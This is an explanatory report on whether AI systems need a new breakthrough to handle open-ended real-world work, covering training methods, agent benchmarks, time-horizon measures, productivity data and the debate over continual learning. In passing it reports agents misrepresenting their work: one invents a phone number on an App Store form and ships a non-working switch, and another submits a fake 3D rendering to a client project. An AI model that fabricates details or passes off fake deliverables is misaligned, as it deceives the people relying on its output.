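# Does AI need a new breakthrough to handle open-ended real-world tasks?

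## What does it mean to say that AI needs a new breakthrough?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are large language models, neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and operate software. They solve research problems in mathematics and write working programs, but they are much less dependable at ordinary jobs whose steps nobody has laid out in advance. Some researchers expect that gap to close as developers keep improving such systems. Others think closing it will require a new idea about how machines learn or represent the world. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, also depends on such an idea.

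### How developers build a current system

A neural network is a program loosely modeled on the brain. Numbers enter at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer transforms them and passes them up, and the top layer gives the output. Every connection between units in these layers has a strength, a number called a weight. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and training means adjusting them.

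Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The network receives a passage of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence about a student who received a lower grade than he deserved. If the text stops just before "deserved", the network should learn to give that word a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Predicting well across trillions of words requires the weights to encode a lot of grammar, a lot of facts and some ability to follow an argument. The K2 Team, a university group in Abu Dhabi, pretrained the largest of its six models on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words),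 according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), its unusually open account of how it built them.

The network is nearly always a transformer, a design from 2017. Its central operation is attention: for each word, the network scores the earlier words for relevance and blends in information from those that score highly. This lets it link a pronoun to a noun several pages back. The largest K2 model repeats this operation in 61 layers.

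After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests with good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. When the reward is based on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT and then brought it to the public with ChatGPT in November 2022.

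Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work through a problem. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, describes the method. o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It averaged 74% on a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. This training usually relies on verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking, for example, whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, the program checks them, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

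An agent is a model running in a loop. The surrounding software, or harness, supplies a task and a list of tools, such as a file reader and a search engine. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next request. On a long job the text outgrows the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once, so developers give agents a notepad. In the simulated company of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the agent's conversation resets every month and only its notes carry over. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ran an imaginary start-up for a year under a similar restriction, and use of the notepad was the strongest predictor of success.

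Notes matter this much because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. The model can use whatever is in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses the benefit once that input is gone. Continual learning would mean lasting improvement from experience on the job, and notes are at best a partial substitute for that.

"The current approach" means a transformer that is pretrained on text and other data, then trained by reinforcement learning and run as an agent with tools. Scaling means giving it more computing power, data or weights (parameters) without changing the basic method. A paradigm is a family of methods with a common design. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is one paradigm, and transformer language models are a smaller paradigm within it.

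### An exam question and a month-end close

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. A task is open-ended if nobody has fixed its steps, information or standard of success in advance, as is the case in most real jobs.

*Is it All Hype?* (Eulerich and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT passed four professional accounting exams with an average of 85.1% after the researchers added worked examples to the prompt and gave it a calculator and other resources. About half of human candidates fail the best known of these, the American CPA exam, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT4 Passes the CPA Exam, But It's Not Yet an Accountant* (2023). An exam question contains nearly everything the candidate needs to answer it, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next.

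To close a firm's books at the end of the month, by contrast, an accountant has to check that the records agree, find what is wrong and carry the right balances forward. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 tasks of this kind, built around ten invented companies, plus a few public samples. In one sample, the agent is given a law firm's 90 files and a short request to reconcile the ledger of costs the firm has advanced for clients and check that those costs are classified correctly. The request does not list the files that matter. The ledger and the main accounts agree because both show a balance of zero, but $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees that should have been recorded as advances was recorded as ordinary expenses. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made 41 tool calls without opening the document that governs how the firm recovers such costs. It reported that the accounts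 needed no dollar adjustment, and met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

In July 2026 the best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria across the 160 tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. By December the top score on Mercor's public leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, was 71.5%, though on a different set of 100 tasks. These figures probably understate how well the models do everyday bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues picked tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. But the test is also easier than the job in some ways, because every task has an answer key and the agent never has to decide whether to ask somebody.

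### Three claims in one

The statement that AI needs a new breakthrough usually bundles three claims together:

1. The current approach, however far developers scale it, will not handle open-ended tasks reliably.
2. What it lacks is a new idea, and more engineering will not make up for that.
3. Capable AI is therefore far off.

In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning gave a well-known version of the opening claim, which The Yale Review article quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". This claim covers only systems trained on language alone. The agents of 2026 also learn by acting in software environments where a program checks the outcome, so the claim could be true without ruling out their success.

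Scaling could also fall short without AI needing a new idea. Benchek and colleagues interpret their accounting results roughly this way. A purpose-built harness raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and a bigger budget helped mainly the models that a very tight one had limited. Most of the failures they examined in the three best models were reasoning errors, often made with the right documents. Even so, they expect the remedy to be accounting-specific training that teaches models to carry results through and to refuse entries that the evidence does not support. Such training would be engineering on the existing design, though they did not train a model to test whether it would work.

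Even if AI needs a new idea, that idea could arrive soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI, but disputes that AGI must therefore be far off. He thinks AI companies already have candidate ideas and computers large enough to test them. The claim that AGI is far off because scaling will fail needs a further premise about how quickly new ideas come. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) offers one through an invented character called Skeptic, who argues that fixing the shortage of training data would require a bigger jump than the one from the networks of the 1990s to the transformer, which took more than 20 years. This argument is about the history of research, so one can reject it and still accept all of Skeptic's criticisms of the models.

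Capable AI could be far off even if it needs no new idea. For example, every profession might need its own training data and graders, and these might be slow to build.

### How large might the missing idea be?

People who agree that AI is missing something can mean very different things. The smallest change they might mean is a better training recipe, which keeps the network's design but changes what it learns from, in what order, or for what reward. For instance, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of their largest model in five domains, such as search and tool use, and then merged the copies' weights into one model. The merging takes a few minutes.

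Replacing one part of the transformer while keeping the rest is a somewhat larger change. Standard attention compares every word with every earlier one, so long texts require a lot of computation. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, in three of every four layers. It can take in a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation it would need if every layer used standard attention. Developers routinely make changes like this, and hardly anyone calls them breakthroughs.

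A new architecture would replace the transformer but still be a form of deep learning. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes Yann LeCun as thinking that the first AGIs may well be deep learning systems but will not be language models. A more radical breakthrough would replace deep learning itself. According to Alexander, even Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, expects deep learning to be combined with something else rather than replaced. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one. This analogy is decent evidence for some kind of neural network but weaker evidence for today's training methods, and Alexander grants that deep learning is not exactly like the brain.

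We can know that AI lacks an ability without knowing how large an advance it would take to add it. Continual learning, for example, might need only a better method for taking and using notes, or it might need a network that safely changes its own weights while it works.

If a breakthrough is a new idea that changes how AI systems learn or represent the world, rather than a refinement of the current approach, then a new architecture would usually count as one, but a new component usually would not. Training recipes are harder to classify, because a new recipe can change how a system learns without changing the network's architecture.

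### The counting problem

This happened in 2024, when OpenAI trained models to reason at length. François Chollet had designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a "genuine breakthrough" and concluded that the 2019 to 2023 practice of training bigger versions of the same kind of model on more data had not been enough. The programmer Simon Willison was not sure that o3 still counted as a language model. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes the 2024 change as a separate entry, alongside the transformer.

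Others attribute the same models to scaling. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, Nat McAleese of OpenAI described them as still "just" large language models with reinforcement learning added. *o1: A Technical Primer* treats the time a model spends thinking as one more quantity to scale. Asked about reinforcement learning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he still held the hypothesis he had in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that it had never been about language models in particular.

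Whether "scaling alone" succeeded depends on whether reasoning training counts as a refinement or as a breakthrough that scaling needed. Forecasts have the same ambiguity. In December 2023 Patel gave a 70% chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would produce AGI by 2040, but "algorithmic progress" could include almost any new idea. Patel's two opposing characters, Skeptic and Believer, could both have claimed o1 as a vindication. Skeptic had complained that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities, while Believer had predicted that it would start to work once models got hard problems right some of the time.

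The size of the effect does not settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% that October. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Epoch AI links both accelerations only roughly to reasoning models, and the first began five months before o1 appeared. A good idea and a large increase in computing power would both speed up progress, so the acceleration alone does not show which was responsible.

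It is more useful to name what developers changed besides scale, and this report does so from here on. OpenAI seems to have kept the same network from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, since SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that all three share one base model. If so, Chollet's remark that "architecture is everything" can only refer to the system around the network. OpenAI changed the training signal to reward success at well-defined goals, and it let the model use more computing on each answer. It then scaled up the new method. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that o3 received about ten times as much reasoning training as o1. Solving these puzzles therefore took a new training method, which is a smaller change than Chollet's wording suggests but a larger one than making GPT-4 bigger.

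## How well do AI systems handle open-ended real-world tasks today?

Paid work, unlike Chollet's grid puzzles, usually has no single correct answer, so testing an AI on it requires people who can judge whether a result is good enough. Such tests are slow, expensive and rare. On one of the broadest, agents failed almost every project in October 2025. By November 2026, the best agent completed about two in five.

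### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already finished. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's result. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

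An agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgment instead of a checklist because work can satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some results had several faults. Agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They did better at separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and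 coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to the agents' inability to check and fix their work. The problem was worst in fields like architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. (Early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%, based on the 218 projects Fable 5 had attempted before US export controls interrupted the test.) The models were newer, but the Center had also improved the harness. According to a Chinese account of the results, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), one agent did the job while another played a demanding client, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The second agent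 sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's prices were higher.

Four months later Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave much higher figures for newer models.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
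| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

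The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is surprisingly large. Better vision may explain part of it. Scores rose from 44.8% to 73.4% on a test of reading charts, but only from 61.5% to 66.1% on another test of knowledge work. Many projects in the index involve drawings, 3D models or video, so an agent that sees better can catch mistakes it used to miss. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Mazeika and colleagues found a year earlier.

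The best model still fails at nearly three in five projects, and its closest rivals fail at about four in five. In July, agents were weakest at work in professional software. According to 新智元, they had trouble opening a file in the right program, operating it and judging the result as a paying client would. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 handed in a fake rendering, which evaluators could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. AI judges had the same weakness as the agents, and when the Center tried them in place of people, they overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold.

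Human judges may also become less reliable as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree about as often. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on a model that passes 41% of the time.

The index also leaves out a lot of what makes jobs open-ended. It has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and every brief contains enough information to do the work. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from 2025, gives planning a child's summer as an example of a harder kind of task. The planner has to find out what the child, the parents and the friends' families want, decide when to follow up with them, and keep track of hundreds of constraints. An agent could score 100% on the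 index and still plan the summer badly.

### One long task at a time

Another way to test an agent is to give it one large real-world job and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They think benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model may do well on the test and worse on the job. But an agent that could do the job may fail the test because it runs into a CAPTCHA, or because several hundred attempts at $1,000 each would be too expensive.

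Their project, CRUX, therefore runs very few tasks and lets people step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested. The researchers record every intervention, read the agent's logs and publish the cost. This shows roughly the best an agent can do under good conditions, but not how often it would succeed.

In the first CRUX test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the publishing process than in the code. That process included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of credentials it had already received.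 The agent asked for help with the credentials and recovered once someone answered.

The run cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being prompted, it cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 by passing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. It also made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. Recording the run only as a pass would have left out all of these details.

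AI companies publish similar demonstrations, often with less detail. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and several coauthors pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted the run as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

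The next CRUX test went much worse for the agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

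The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and assembled complete papers. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' research judgment was poor. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When their reviewing agent repeatedly rejected their drafts, they added caveats and kept the same direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

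GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own harness, failed on one of the questions in nearly all the same ways. Two questions are a tiny sample, the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since August 2026. But the agents had money left over, so a tight budget does not explain the result.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred tasks, mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.

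The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. With time on a logarithmic scale, its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. If b is 0.5, it would be one hour. The flatter the curve, the further apart the two figures are.

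METR says that the 50% and 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which an agent is predicted to succeed 50% and 80% of the time, have followed very similar trends. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* observed that they began to diverge in early 2026. If that is right, success rates now fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and a task's length has become a weaker predictor of whether an agent will complete it.

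GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, gives 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both from early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, after METR corrected an initial figure of 14.5 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more, but when METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

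METR has been running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks in its original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. These figures are also old, because several generations of models have come out since Opus 4.6.

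A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day and a half of somebody's job. METR times people who, like new hires, have no background in the project, and an experienced employee would often need much less time for the same work. METR's tasks also have complete instructions, clear success criteria and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graded on the whole result rather than only on what an automatic test could check.

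Outside software, a task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI agents. 新智元 reports that longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were not reliably harder for the agents. Kapoor and colleagues note that time horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for text tasks. An agent that can write code for hours may therefore fail a short job that requires dragging objects around a screen. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. So the trend may carry over to other kinds of work, as forecasts based on time horizons require, even though the number of hours does not.

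### Why small error rates matter

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step job, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job. For a 1,000-step job, the chance is about 0.004%.

An error doesn't have to ruin the job if the agent notices and repairs it. An agent that repairs half of its errors finishes the 100 steps about 61% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, lasting errors fall from 1% to 0.1% per step and the chance of success rises to about 90%. But if it also spoils 1% of the steps it had got right, the chance of success drops to about 33%, lower than if it had never checked its work.

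The critic in the Center for AI Safety's harness was meant to catch such errors, and the Center thought it was why extra spending led to better work. But the CRUX research test shows that noticing a problem is not always enough. The agents' final reviews mentioned most of the flaws the human graders considered fatal, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues say the agents treated them all as about equally important.

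The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would include at least one success 98% of the time. Repeated failure on the same tasks looks more like a missing skill than bad luck, and retrying does not fix that. The skill could still be an ordinary one that more training would supply.

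### What happens to programmers' output

Programming offers evidence from companies that use agents every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

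Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. With strict controls for the calendar month, the increase was about 50%. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

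With the extra code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. A small number of very active contributors seem to account for this gap, since it disappears when each contributor counts equally.

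The software company took ten months to nearly double its output, even with no limit on spending for AI tools. This may be because companies are slow to reorganize around the new tools, or because agents lack some ability that the rest of the work requires. The gradual rise that He and colleagues observed supports the first explanation. Three new models came out during their study, including two that were considered large advances at the time, but the researchers could not separate the models' effects on output. If ability had been the main limit, we would expect output to jump visibly after a better model came out. This evidence is not very strong, because the company's records do not show when each developer switched models, and the share of pull requests written by AI did rise fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

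Another of their findings fits better with the explanation that AI systems lack a necessary ability. Output rose most in code repositories created since 2022 and hardly at all in older ones, although both belonged to the same company and its developers had the same tools. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so an agent can't look them up. But mistakes in old code can also do more damage, and developers may have been more careful with it.

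The review bottleneck is partly caused by the limits of what agents can do. Companies need people to read AI-written code because they can't yet rely on agents to catch their own mistakes, and an agent that repaired nearly all its errors would need much less supervision.

The agents in the Remote Labor Index and the CRUX research test worked alone and had the files and tools they needed, so slow organizations cannot explain their failures. That makes the two rejected papers, though a small sample, better evidence of a missing ability than any of the productivity figures.

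## Is learning on the job the missing ability?

The agents in the CRUX research test dropped good hypotheses after one weak experiment. A supervisor would correct a research student who did this, and over time the student would mostly stop. The agents will repeat the mistake on their next project because their weights do not change while they work. Some researchers think this inability to learn on the job explains most of the gap between AI systems and employees, while others think notes and better training can make up for it.

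In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that on-the-job learning matters. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by cleaning up transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. He rated them 5 out of 10, which impressed him, but he complained that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, and he had no way to give a model that kind of practice.

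Patel compares prompting a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks no notes would ever be good enough. Models do learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph, their suggestions for the next one improved, but they lost this improvement when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

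Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected this ability to learn on the job to be enormously valuable, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in different jobs.

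Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people and models differ in degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice whether something went well and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn each lesson, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. Agents were failing at programming tasks that take a person three hours, usually because they got confused.

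The Remote Labor Index supports Greenblatt on this point. Its typical project is too short for a professional to learn much on the job, so an agent that fails is mostly missing something the professional knew at the start. Agents' scores have also risen steeply, which better models and harnesses can explain even if agents learn nothing from one project to the next. But the index cannot test Patel's main claim, which is about working for the same employer for six months.

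Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to training a model and then freezing it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the pair's start-up, Oak Lab, he calls the term "continual learning" redundant because all learning is continual. His argument rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Anything an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

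Sutton thinks artificially generated training data cannot solve this, because the program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and correcting it, and asked why the agent could not do that itself.

The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect that a useful agent must adapt to its workplace. It does not show that the agent has to adapt by changing its weights, since an agent can also look up a client's unusual rules in a file.

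### Why notes might not be enough

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that some kinds of learning do require changing a model's weights. He starts with the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, without needing to see an expert play. It begins with random weights, and an update rule keeps changing them so that it plays better the longer it runs.

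Now suppose a developer trains a transformer to imitate this program by predicting its next move, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The training data record the program's moves over a million rounds of learning. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it keep playing. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving and find strategies absent from its training data. He thinks imitating people has the same limit. A language model can write like a person today, or like that person after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but he thinks it cannot reproduce the learning process that changed them, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

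The deep Q network improved by changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to produce the same improvement using only its activations, the temporary numbers its layers compute from the input. In effect, it would have to run a second learning algorithm inside itself. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could do this, because it could search through every possible program until it found the one the deep Q network uses. But training a transformer only searches through what a transformer can compute.

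A transformer can carry out only so many steps in sequence. The standard way to update weights is gradient descent:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the set of weights after t updates, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so a million updates have to happen one after another. But while a transformer computes a token, information can only move up its stack of layers. Even if every layer could perform a whole update, the largest K2 model, which has 61 layers, could perform only 61 updates per token. Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a small number of updates this way.

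Byrnes's main example is a model that has never seen linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Developers would filter the subject, and everything that depends on it, out of the training data. They would then put the textbooks in the model's context window and ask questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, so most sentences in the books would be gibberish to the model. A human beginner would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, and pages that had baffled her would start to make sense. The model's weights would not change as it read, and it would have the same number of layers for every token it wrote.

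Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. His argument also doesn't rule out a system that collects a model's experiences and retrains its weights on them. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train themselves on them, but treats that as a separate question.

Byrnes offers some indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models mainly use concepts from their training. Models also tend to do worse in large private codebases with many peculiarities that appear nowhere on the internet. This fits a finding by He and colleagues that AI raised output much less in old code than in new. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' reports that models were not producing new conceptual frameworks, but those reports came before the major AI-written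 proofs of autumn 2026, so they are now weaker evidence.

### What his critics replied

Several people challenged the argument in the discussion that followed. Their main objection was that a model that reasons in writing can run through its layers repeatedly, because it feeds each token it writes back into the bottom layer. A model with D layers that writes T tokens can therefore take about T × D steps in sequence, which is over 600,000 for 10,000 tokens and 61 layers. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that its early layers can use easily, and to try another when one doesn't work.

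Byrnes answered that if the model cannot understand the textbooks' explanations of what a matrix is, it will not understand its own notes either, because they are just more text of the same kind. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass. The tokens also limit how much information moves from one pass to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits forward, whereas the layers that produced it computed thousands of numbers.

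A transformer also stores the activations it computed for earlier tokens and can use them when processing later ones. One critic argued that these activations can do the same job as changed weights. After the model has written a clear explanation of matrices, for example, the activations stored at the end of that passage could hold a rich representation of the idea. Byrnes pointed out that an early layer can use only what equally early layers computed for previous tokens, not the results from deeper layers. The critic accepted this limit but thought that well-chosen words could get around it.

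Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer had access to the last layer's output for the previous token. This would be a fairly small change to the transformer. If it were enough, Byrnes could be right about today's models, but fixing them could require only one new component instead of a new architecture.

Critics also questioned how often an AI system needs new concepts. Plenty of useful AI research may consist of combining well-developed ideas from statistics, deep learning and software engineering. On this view, AI systems could automate AI research even if they couldn't rediscover linear algebra, and could then help invent whatever they still lack.

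Byrnes concedes that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. If so, his argument leaves a lot of skilled work within reach of frozen models. It applies most strongly to jobs that require building up an understanding that nobody has written down, and it is unclear how many jobs are like that.

### What experiments could decide

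Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and it would require training a model from scratch on carefully filtered data. A language model trained only on old texts, such as Talkie, would be a more convenient subject. Developers could put modern textbooks in one copy's context window, train another copy on the same books, and then give both copies problems that the books do not solve. Some researchers expect that training Talkie on modern data would produce useful scientific ideas much more easily than giving it a context window of ten million tokens, but this is also a guess.

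If the copy with the books in its context succeeded, that would refute Byrnes's strong claim. We would learn less from a failure, because a larger model or better explanations might have worked.

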